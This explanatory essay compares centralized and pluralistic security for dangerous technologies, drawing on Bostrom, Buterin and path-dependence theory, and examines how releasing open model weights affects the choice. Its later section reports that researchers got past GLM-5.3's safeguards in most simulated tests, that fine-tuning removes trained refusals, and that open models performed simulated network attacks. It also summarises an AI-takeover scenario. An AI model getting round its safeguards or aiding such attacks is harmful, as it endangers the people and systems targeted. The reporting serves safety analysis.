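# How early moves by leading AI developers and states may settle the choice between centralized and pluralistic security

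## What are centralized and pluralistic security?

A security architecture is the standing arrangement that determines who may hold dangerous capabilities and who stops their misuse. Every modern country has several. For example, the few governments that own nuclear weapons guard them closely and try to keep anyone else from building one, while people mostly protect their homes from burglary by buying their own locks.

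Centralized and pluralistic security are two approaches to managing the dangers of very powerful technology. Under centralized security, one authority or close group controls dangerous capabilities and enforces limits on everyone else. Under pluralistic security, many independent actors hold strong capabilities, and safety comes from their own defenses and the checks they place on one another. Artificial intelligence has intensified the debate over which is better, because a strong enough AI could speed up the design of both weapons and defenses.

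### One pathogen, two defenses

Suppose progress in biology lets a small group with ordinary training build an airborne virus that kills a large share of the people it infects.

Centralized security aims to prevent anyone from ever building, for example, a dangerous engineered pathogen. An authority licenses laboratories, checks the background of their staff, and controls access to any AI model that could help with the design. Customers order DNA from a handful of closely monitored companies instead of owning synthesis machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), lists several of these measures as partial protection and then discusses much stronger ones.

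Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described the pluralistic version in *d/acc* (2025), short for "defensive acceleration", through an imagined outbreak of a new virus in 2042. Laboratories identified the virus's sequence yesterday, and people can already download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognize it. Within weeks, any modern medical facility will be able to make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Most people do nothing, because filters and ventilation already clean the air in most buildings. A man with an immune condition lets the AI assistant on his own device steer him toward the safest restaurants. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, which is enough to bring the number of new infections per case below one. The outbreak is over two months later, even though nobody kept the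 virus from appearing.

### Why the choice turns on offense and defense

The offense-defense balance is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending, at a given level of technology.

Let N be the number of actors able to build the virus, p the chance that each one tries in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt gets past the defenses and causes a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes per year is N × p × s. Ten million capable actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of trying, would make an average of ten attempts a year, which would soon end civilization if every attempt succeeded.

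A central authority lowers N, the number of capable actors. If it cuts N to a thousand, the expected rate falls to one catastrophe in a thousand years. Pluralistic defenders lower s, the share of attempts that succeed, without reducing N. If only one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, the expected rate is the same with ten million capable actors.

If good defenses are affordable, central control adds little safety, and the authority itself may become tyrannical or make a mistake nobody can correct, a danger the formula leaves out. If no affordable defense changes s much, tolerating millions of capable actors looks reckless. The remaining variable is p, the willingness to attack, and Bostrom argues that working on it won't protect anyone.

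### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is what would have happened if atomic bombs had been easy to make. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any inventive student could have destroyed a city, and Bostrom thinks nothing short of harsh and constant surveillance would have held society together.

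Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing a crime, and no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

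Bostrom arrives at his remedy by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails because other people make the same discovery. Restricting materials works for uranium but would not work for a material as common as glass. Deterrence does nothing against people who don't care whether they are caught, and if one person in a million is like this, a world of eight billion contains eight thousand of them. Bostrom also considers changing people's motives, but he estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk from easy-to-use weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people a given weapon would require. Halving the number lowers it by 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is between 5 and 10 percent of a range three to six orders wide.

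That leaves extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong governance between them. Bostrom imagines policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar of cameras and microphones whose output AI systems check in real time. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He sees governance between states as a response to a danger that watching citizens would not reduce, a weapon so favorable to whoever strikes first that even ordinary governments feel pushed to use it.

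Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he holds that nobody could reasonably be confident it is false. He doesn't say whether the benefits of surveillance and world governance would outweigh the harms, and he warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. He argues against waiting for a dangerous discovery before building a surveillance system, because the system would take years to build and the discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off would solve this problem, but he concedes that a system on standby could tempt a would-be dictator.

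Protective technology plays only a small part in this argument. Bostrom wants more disease monitoring and better air filters, and favors speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones. He doubts this is enough where protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or where destruction keeps the advantage "even at technological maturity", roughly when most possible inventions have been made.

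### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin first proposed an approach that Bostrom doubts, which is to speed up technologies that make defense easier and favor those that do not depend on a powerful center. Buterin's standard example is Switzerland, which can sustain a weak central government and frequent referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The open Eurasian steppe produced the opposite kind of politics. He argues that technology affects how easy defense is, as terrain does, and that people can reshape it.

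Buterin and Bostrom agree on more than one might expect. In *d/acc*, Buterin grants that when defense is hard, a war of all against all is likely, followed by rule by the strongest. He criticizes people who want to decentralize AI without considering defense, because someone can then pose as the protector and stay in power permanently. But he rejects the assumptions that the balance between offense and defense is fixed and that a trustworthy center exists. He notes that government-funded virus research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. The origin of the virus remains disputed, so the second example is stronger. He expects any government that passes safety rules to exempt its own military, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster. AI also worsens the problem of despotism.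 Past rulers could not watch everyone, but a regime with automated surveillance might be able to, and that could let it last forever.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin gave rough estimates of how much biological defenses could reduce the spread of disease. He was replying to a widely read scenario in which a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, wipes out humanity with engineered diseases. Better air quality might cut transmission fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, within the 10-to-20-fold range he gives, and he concludes that even measles could no longer spread.

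A measles case infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, by the usual textbook figure. An 18-fold reduction in transmission would therefore just about stop measles, but a tenfold reduction would not. The three factors can simply be multiplied only if they work independently and nearly everyone adopts them. Still, Buterin's argument does not require perfect protection. He argues that a good chance of an attack partly failing would deter an attacker who already holds a strong position and has something to lose. The individuals Bostrom describes cannot be deterred, so only the defenses themselves would protect against them.

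### What nobody knows about the balance

The balance may well differ from one field to another. Buterin expects computer security to heavily favor defense in the long run, because once software developers have the same superhuman bug-finding tools as attackers, they can remove flaws before release. Part of his evidence is a trend line in bug rates compiled by an AI research tool, which is weak support for a claim about the long run. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts in the field. He also says that his biological argument does not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, though he thinks defenses against both are easier to picture.

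Unevenness of this kind matters if an attacker needs only one opening. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is true of hostile AI systems. In its account, defenders have to obey the law and attackers don't, and a decisive win in one field could bring down the defenses in all the others. If that is right, defenders could lose even when the balance favors them on average, because the outcome depends on the field where they are weakest.

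Buterin had asked for technologies that "armor the sheep" over ones that hunt the wolves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario Buterin was answering, agreed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that armor is better where it exists, but noted that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers because body armor for everyone isn't feasible. He thinks offense generally beats defense with advanced AI, and he fears that defenders whose AI is six months behind the attacker's would lose. The researcher Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that an AI takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so defenders could probably survive a six-month gap. They disagree about how fast things happen in the physical world, and neither has a measurement that would settle it.

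Nobody knows what the offense-defense balance will be once the relevant technologies mature. Buterin calls both his own arguments and the scenario he criticizes speculative. Bostrom treats a lasting advantage for destruction over defense as possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

### Mixed forms

Few people who have thought about this want a purely centralized or purely pluralistic system. The simplest mixture centralizes control over some capabilities and leaves others open. For example, Bostrom's idea of having a handful of monitored DNA suppliers would tightly control one dangerous step and leave most of biology open to anyone. Kokotajlo's advice to decide case by case leads to a similar arrangement.

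Another way to combine the two is to use central control temporarily, while pluralistic defenses develop. If milder rules prove insufficient, Buterin would accept emergency limits on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Every industrial-scale AI machine would carry a chip that stops working unless it receives three signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt. The signatures would work for all the machines or none, so nobody could quietly exempt an army. In a crisis, the signatories could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He regards this as a stopgap because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

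The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind Kokotajlo's scenario, proposed a different combination of the two in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and forcing AI companies to be more open, and would spread power across more companies and countries. Someone would have to enforce the delay, even as more companies and countries gained the capability.

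All of these schemes need someone to decide what the center controls and what everybody may have. Giving the center too much or too little control is harmful, and the right division depends on the same unknown balance.

### Who is acting in the meantime

The frontrunners, the few companies and states that lead in AI capabilities or computing power, are already acting while the choice between centralized and pluralistic security remains open. Every few months, they decide how to release their models. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests or cut off a user. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine its behavior), and no developer can recall the copies. The frontrunners also decide where to build data centers, whom to sell chips to, and which governments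 to work with.

*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog, says that AI systems in the United States are becoming larger and more expensive, restrictions on closed models are growing, and the country is falling behind in open-weight models. Its author, who works on AI safety, worries that concentrated power could be the "default path" but insists it is not inevitable.

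The default architecture is the one that results if everyone keeps making decisions for local reasons, such as revenue, rivalry or a recent security scare, and nobody decides between centralized and pluralistic security. It could turn out to be either. A choice is deliberate if a body that could decide otherwise compares the architectures and gives its reasons. Early steps can make later ones harder to take, so there is a risk that a default will be in place before anyone has made that comparison.

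A deliberate choice would not be enough, because the wrong people might make it. Bostrom acknowledges that his argument would be satisfied if one superpower became dominant enough to impose safety on everybody else, but most of the world would have had no part in that choice. Legitimate authority is the right to make a decision that binds others, not just the power to impose it. *My techno-optimism* reports informal online polls in which Buterin asked respondents to choose between a ten-year delay of a dangerous technology and a monopoly over it. They overwhelmingly preferred the delay, whichever of three monopolists he proposed. His followers are not representative of humanity, but the result suggests how people may react when somebody else picks their protector.

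The accumulated decisions of leading AI developers and states may settle the choice between centralized and pluralistic security before anyone makes it deliberately. It is also unclear who has the right to make that choice for everyone else.

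## How can early steps settle an outcome nobody chose?

Early steps can settle an outcome when each step makes the next one in the same direction more likely. A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. The usual cause is increasing returns, meaning that each adoption of an option makes the next more attractive. The process may end in lock-in, a state in which leaving would require greater sacrifices than the actors in a position to leave are willing or able to make.

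The economist Brian Arthur, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random. If one side gets far enough ahead, driving on the other becomes dangerous and everyone adopts the more common side. Nobody chose that side for the island, and the cause may have been as small as a dog running into the road. Once everyone drives on the same side, paying a few drivers to switch would only cause accidents.

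### Arthur's model

Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) made the mathematical version of this story famous. Four leading journals had rejected the work over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

In the model, two options, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter chooses once and never changes. An adopter who prefers A values the options like this:

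value of A = a + r × n(A)

value of B = b + r × n(B)

Here a and b are what the options are worth to this adopter before anyone else has chosen, with a larger than b. The number of people who have already adopted each option is n(A) or n(B), and r is the value that each earlier adoption adds. The adopter gives up on A when B is worth more, which happens when

n(B) − n(A) > (a − b) / r

Someone who naturally prefers A will choose B only if B's lead exceeds the strength of that preference divided by the value of one adoption. The same rule applies in reverse to people who prefer B.

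While neither option is far ahead, people choose the one they naturally prefer, and the lead rises and falls at random. Once the lead passes the threshold, even people who would naturally prefer the other option join the leader, so the lead can only grow. Arthur showed that if the benefits of an option keep rising as more people adopt it, one option eventually takes the whole market with probability one. An observer who knew every adopter's preferences, but not the order in which they arrived, could not predict which option would win.

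He also described the opposite case. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites, so a new adopter has a reason to choose a less popular option. This limits how far any option can get ahead, and in his symmetric model the market ends up near an even split whatever happened early on.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.5, with mirror-image values for people who prefer B. The two options are then worth the same at a lead of (10 − 8) / 0.5 = 4, which is the threshold. If adopters facing a tie keep their original preference, they switch at a lead of five.

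If the two options start level, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. In a random walk with equal steps, one of them gains a lead of five after an average of 5 × 5 = 25 arrivals, so the contest is usually short.

If A has a head start of two adopters, it needs three more to reach its threshold, while B has to gain seven. A's chance of winning rises to (2 + 5) / (5 + 5), or 70 percent, although A is no better than it was before. This head start helps A nearly as much as a ten-point majority in adopters' preferences would. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, gives a formula for unequal groups. By that formula, if 55 percent of adopters preferred A, it would win from a level start about 73 percent of the time.

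Changing course also gets more expensive. When A's lead has just reached five, a subsidy slightly above 0.5 is enough to make the next B-preferring adopter choose B. Twenty adopters later, A leads by 25 and the subsidy has to exceed 10.5, which is more than B was worth to B-preferring adopters at the beginning.

Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favorite should steer adoption toward it at the outset. But people usually know least about a technology at that stage, a difficulty called the Collingridge dilemma. He also thought a government would struggle to keep two options with increasing returns in balance, because a small subsidy to the one behind does nothing and a large one drives out the leader. Mixed security architectures would therefore be hard to sustain if both of their parts have strong increasing returns. Two options can still share the market if the benefits of further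 adoption eventually level off.

A mixture can also become hard to change. The political scientist Paul Pierson, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), uses the example of an urn (unrelated to Bostrom's) that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one-half to two-thirds. After a thousand draws, one more ball hardly changes the odds. The proportions settle, but they could settle at 90 percent red or 20 percent, and a second urn would probably settle at a different proportion. A mixture of centralized and pluralistic security could likewise become stable at proportions nobody chose.

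### Where increasing returns come from

Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur's later work. Large set-up costs give people a reason to stick with what they have built. Users and producers learn with practice. Coordination makes an option more useful when others adopt it too. *Path Dependence* uses track gauge as its standard example, since a railway gains when its neighbors share its gauge. Finally, people try to pick the winner, and an option can win because enough of them expect it to.

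Either security architecture could benefit from all four mechanisms. An authority that licenses dangerous capabilities would be expensive to set up and would get better with experience. Its licenses would be more useful if other countries recognized them, and companies would design their products around its rules if they expected it to last. Under pluralistic security, defenders who share open tools would also learn from one another, and each new user would give others more reason to improve the tools. The theory alone therefore doesn't favor either architecture.

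The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces it to the inventor Christopher Sholes, who rearranged an alphabetical keyboard so that his typewriter's metal arms would jam less often. The Remington company had nearly finished the layout by 1873. Sales were poor, and the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs that avoided jamming soon appeared. Some had a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. But by the mid-1890s the industry was moving toward QWERTY.

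David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists learned on Remington's layout. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing a machine's layout was getting cheaper, so rival manufacturers switched to the layout typists already knew, without anyone designing the system as a whole.

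David also argued that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard, citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gains from retraining typists on the newer Dvorak layout covered the cost within ten days of full-time work. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis reject this claim in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), citing their earlier study of the keyboard's history. If they are right, QWERTY may be a good keyboard, but David's account would still explain how an industry could adopt one layout without anybody comparing the alternatives on behalf of everyone who would type on it.

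### When the adopters are few and large

Arthur's assumptions fit typists much better than they fit the frontrunners in AI. He assumes an unlimited number of adopters who can't delay their choice and don't try to influence one another, and technologies that nobody owns. The AI frontrunners are few and large, and each plans its moves with the others in mind.

If one company or state in the invented example counts for five ordinary adopters, its first move alone reaches the threshold and settles the outcome. The outcome then depends less on luck than on who moves first and what that actor wants. It is also easier to explain afterward, because a large government contract leaves more evidence than a small accident does.

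Strategic behavior could speed up lock-in or prevent it. Frontrunners who expect one architecture to prevail may join it early and thereby make it prevail. Arthur found that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse. But a frontrunner could also anticipate the threshold and hold back, or fund an alternative so that it survives. Arthur's 1983 paper left strategy and waiting as open questions, so the model's percentages are not reliable for AI. The mechanism might still apply, but showing that it does requires evidence from each case.

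### How a submarine engine shaped civilian nuclear power

The history of nuclear power is closer to the frontrunners' situation, because one large government customer made the important early move. Most of the world's power reactors use light water, which is ordinary water that cools the reactor and slows its neutrons. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light water became dominant even though people considered it inferior to other reactor technologies. The US Navy adopted it early for submarines and developed it extensively. By the time a market for civilian power stations emerged, light water had a long head start, and it was well established before its rivals were ready to compete.

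The Navy needed a compact engine that would work under the sea. It had no reason to consider which reactor would be best for generating the world's electricity, but its choice did much to determine which type was used for that purpose.

Public money also drove the growth of the civilian industry. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) describes a federal policy of encouraging utilities to invest in nuclear power, partly to keep the country competitive in atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge, accounted for about 20 percent of federal research spending just after the Second World War and about 10 percent by the early 1960s. Around 40 percent of its research budget went to power reactors. Congress also limited the industry's liability for accidents. The study estimates, with high uncertainty, that this protection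 was worth at least as much through 2005 as the commission spent on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972.

These figures show that a government was paying for much of the development and carrying some of the risk. So, unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, these adopters were not choosing freely among options at their natural prices. The figures cover nuclear power in general, so they don't show how much of light water's success came from its head start.

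Light-water reactors became dominant, but Canada built its nuclear power stations around heavy-water reactors, which run on unenriched uranium. A large head start can therefore leave room for an alternative if some government is willing to pay for one.

### Why politics may be harder to reverse than markets

Security architectures are political institutions, and Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to increasing returns. One reason is that political action is usually collective. A new party or treaty achieves little unless many join, so people try to back whatever they expect to succeed. The side that comes second may also get nothing, which gives people more reason to avoid backing a likely loser.

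Institutions add to the problem because they bind people who dislike them. Citizens can't escape a bad law as easily as customers can leave a bad shop. People also build careers, skills and alliances around the existing rules, which gives them a reason to defend those rules.

Political authority can reinforce itself more directly. Whoever makes the rules can change them to gain more power, so a small advantage may become a large one. This is the most obvious danger of centralized security. An authority that controls dangerous capabilities could deny them to anyone who might challenge it, and advanced AI might make that denial much easier to enforce. Pluralistic security would also be hard to reverse. Once many actors hold a capability, a government has to find and disarm all of them to restore central control, and it can't recall an open-weight model at all.

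Politics is also hard to learn from. A company can look at its profits, but voters and officials have no such measure, and they tend to accept evidence that fits what they already believe. Learning is especially hard when the goal is security against rare catastrophes. Ten years without a disaster might mean that a security architecture works, or only that nobody has tried to cause one yet.

Pierson thinks a failing institution is more likely to survive than a failing company. It usually has no competitor ready to replace it. Politicians focus on the next election, while the benefits of reform may come much later. Many political systems are also designed to make change difficult, for example by requiring several bodies to agree to it. Liebowitz and Margolis mention a related idea from the economist Oliver Williamson, that the parties to a political bargain may intentionally lock it in by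 making it hard to change, so that nobody can back out.

Some of Pierson's evidence for persistence comes from Theda Skocpol, who identified 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled at least 1 percent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for five decades or more. This shows that large organizations often last, but they may have lasted because members liked them rather than because leaving was hard. Pierson also accepts that competition matters in some parts of politics, including international relations. A state with a bad security architecture might lose ground to states with better ones, so lock-in within one country need not become global.

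### When is lock-in a mistake?

The main criticism of this literature is that its authors move too quickly from "history influenced the outcome" to "the outcome is bad." Liebowitz and Margolis separate three degrees of path dependence:

| Degree | What happened | Was it an avoidable error? |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects, but the result is as good as any alternative | No |
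| Second | The result turned out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time | No |
| Third | The result is worse, and a better option was both known and feasible, then or later | Yes |

Liebowitz and Margolis think that the first two degrees of path dependence are everywhere and don't challenge ordinary economics. The first arises because anything durable has lasting effects, and the second because people with limited knowledge sometimes make choices they later regret. Only the third degree means that the market failed, and they think it is rare.

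Their argument starts from an example in Arthur's 1989 paper. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, so A wins, although B would be better for everyone if more than thirty people used it. This assumes that all users benefit from later adoptions, which is one of two readings they consider. If the adopters know these figures and expect a large market, they can choose B from the start. If nobody knows the figures, the mistake is unavoidable. It is avoidable only if somebody knows that B is better and fails to profit from knowing it. The owner of B could, for instance, pay the first few users to adopt it and recover the money once it became popular.

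Videocassettes are their historical example. Sony introduced its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. The rival VHS format arrived in the summer of 1977 with twice the recording time, and within months it was outselling the Beta format. By 1984, every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. In Arthur's model, buyers cared so much about recording time that Sony's lead never reached the threshold. The case is good evidence that a better product can overcome an early lead, at least when the lead is fairly short and a large company has a financial interest in promoting the alternative.

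Pierson replies that unavoidable mistakes still matter to anyone who wants to know why a society ended up as it did. He also points out that the market remedy works only if somebody can own the long-term benefits. No investor can own a good constitution and profit from it fifty years later, and the same is true of a security architecture. A frontrunner that gave up revenue or military advantage to keep a better architecture possible would bear the whole loss, while everyone else shared the benefit.

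David defines a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including chance events, can have an important influence on the result. A sequence could fit this definition even if its result were excellent, so David's position does not depend on inefficiency either. His longer reply to the critics, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, treats the idea as part of a broader attempt to make social science historical.

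Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) later wrote that claims of inferior lock-in had no empirical support in private markets, but that "in nonmarket contexts less is known." Security architectures belong mostly to nonmarket contexts, so the critics' doubts about keyboards and video recorders don't show that political lock-in is rare, though they are a good reason to demand evidence.

Even first-degree path dependence would matter for the choice between centralized and pluralistic security. If early steps settle the architecture, most people lose their say in it, even when the result is good and nobody made an avoidable error.

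### When early steps provoke resistance

Increasing returns are not inevitable, since an early step can also make people push back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, applies path dependence to AI and lists the choice between open-weight and closed models among the early decisions that may shape later ones. But it also criticizes two prominent scenarios in which humans gradually lose power to AI, for including only feedback that strengthens the trend. People who expect to lose from a technology may organize against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023.

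Something similar could happen to either security architecture. Tighter central control might persuade excluded states to build their own capabilities, and a disaster under pluralistic security might create overwhelming demand for a central authority. Each architecture would then become less attractive as it spread, like Arthur's hydroelectric dams. Jedlička relies on historical analogies, however, and concedes that the machine breakers often had only a short-lived effect. Resistance could therefore help keep the alternatives open, but it is not a reliable way to do so.

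Governments can also end a contest directly. Jedlička notes that the Gauge Act of 1846 settled Britain's dispute over railway track width. Lock-in followed, but a legislature had at least considered the alternatives.

### A test for early steps

The theory and its critics suggest three questions to ask about an early step by a frontrunner:

1. Does the step reinforce itself, by making further steps in the same direction more likely?
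2. Does it remove alternatives, or make them too expensive to return to?
3. Was a better feasible option known at the time?

An early step is most likely to settle the larger outcome if it both makes further steps in the same direction more likely and removes alternatives. Some steps do only one of these. Sony's early sales made Betamax more useful to the next buyer, but they didn't stop a competitor from introducing VHS. A country that dismantles its only research program may lose an option without making other countries any more likely to do the same.

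Early moves can easily look self-reinforcing when they are not. If two governments adopt similar rules, the first may have influenced the second, or both may have reacted to the same security scare. Good evidence of self-reinforcement would show that the second government acted differently because the first had already moved. Evidence about the loss of alternatives would show what a reversal would require and whether anyone is able and willing to provide it.

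We can tell an avoidable error from bad luck by asking what people knew at the time. The Navy's choice of reactor reinforced itself and made the alternatives much harder to pursue, but probably nobody knew then which reactor would be best for civilian power. Even now, the designs are hard to compare fairly because the rejected ones never received the same investment. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a later model of Cowan's in which every trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits. People can then settle on the worse technology because they never learned enough about the better one. A planner who paid for more trials of the neglected option might prevent this, so failing to experiment can be an avoidable error.

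Since nobody knows whether centralized or pluralistic security is better, favoring one of them isn't enough to make a step a mistake under this test. An alternative is better for this purpose if it would have met the same immediate need with similar expense and effort while making it easier to change course. For example, a government that needs to restrict a dangerous capability at once could give the restriction an expiry date, so that keeping it requires a new decision.

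## What does releasing model weights settle?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, access to that model can't be restricted again, because nobody can recall all the copies. The developer can still choose whether to release its next model. But several developers now publish strong models every few months, mostly for business reasons, and any future security architecture will have to account for the models already released.

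### From upload to loss of control

A developer releases a model's weights by uploading them to a public site such as Hugging Face. In doing so, it permanently gives up the power to watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

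Some safeguards are trained into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests. People who hold the weights can train the model further, and AISI says this often reverses the refusals easily. Other safeguards are separate programs that screen requests or monitor the model, and they protect only the service that runs them. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced both kinds for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They published this through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and report that the same techniques failed against safeguarded versions of Anthropic's Claude models.

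Once a developer releases a model's weights, people build on the model. They can adapt it to their own work, keep their data private and pay only for computing, and no provider can change or retire a model they depend on. For example, Rio de Janeiro's city government built its own model on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to an article in Lawfare. Each project like this gives somebody a reason to want the next version of the released model, which is the kind of increasing return Arthur described.

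It is less clear how strongly this ties users to one supplier. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the worldwide spread of Chinese open-weight models might change which countries rely on which for technology. Users can switch from one set of weights to another fairly easily, but the data centers and services around them are harder to replace. A second Lawfare article compares free weights to the subsidized equipment that once helped Chinese telecom companies enter markets in poorer countries.

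### What can still change after a release

In terms of the pathogen example, a published model raises N, the number of actors able to attack, for every kind of attack it makes easier. No later law can bring N all the way back down, because a government can forbid its own companies to use the model, but a criminal who has the files will keep them.

A developer can still delay, weaken or cancel its next release, or change the license. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT license, which lets people do almost anything with the model, but the next version came with a different license, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published its model Kimi K3 under a license of its own, according to TechInformed. Such terms matter to companies that could be sued, but they do very little to stop attackers.

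Hardware is the other thing that can still be controlled. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a top consumer graphics card. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3. So most people who can download these models can't run them at home and have to rent machines. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. Large data centers are a plausible chokepoint because their owners can refuse customers.

 

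But some of these models are already cheap to run. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 to run on two of Anthropic's closed models, compared with an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Hardware is also improving, so Buterin regards limits on compute as only a stopgap.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Frontier lag is the time between the best closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. A central authority can keep a new capability limited to a few actors for that long before someone publishes an equivalent.

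AISI measures the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests, finding the closed model that performs most like each open one, and counting the months between their release dates. It used two kinds of hacking test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. Some were within reach of a data analyst, and others needed more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

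The second kind of test was a long attack on a simulated company network. One of these, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is a little under seven months older. AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on these two results for GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than seven months. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

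AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated how far behind they were.

### Kimi K3 and the models after it

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Within a day it had passed Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking of models for web design, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together before the weights came out. On a multi-step attack test called "The Last Ones", UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack once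 in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times. In a test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which the best closed models managed about 20 times.

The lag is hard to express as one number. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones" in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). K3 completed it about three months later, but unreliably. The lag was therefore about three months if measured by a single success, but K3 had not yet caught up in reliability.

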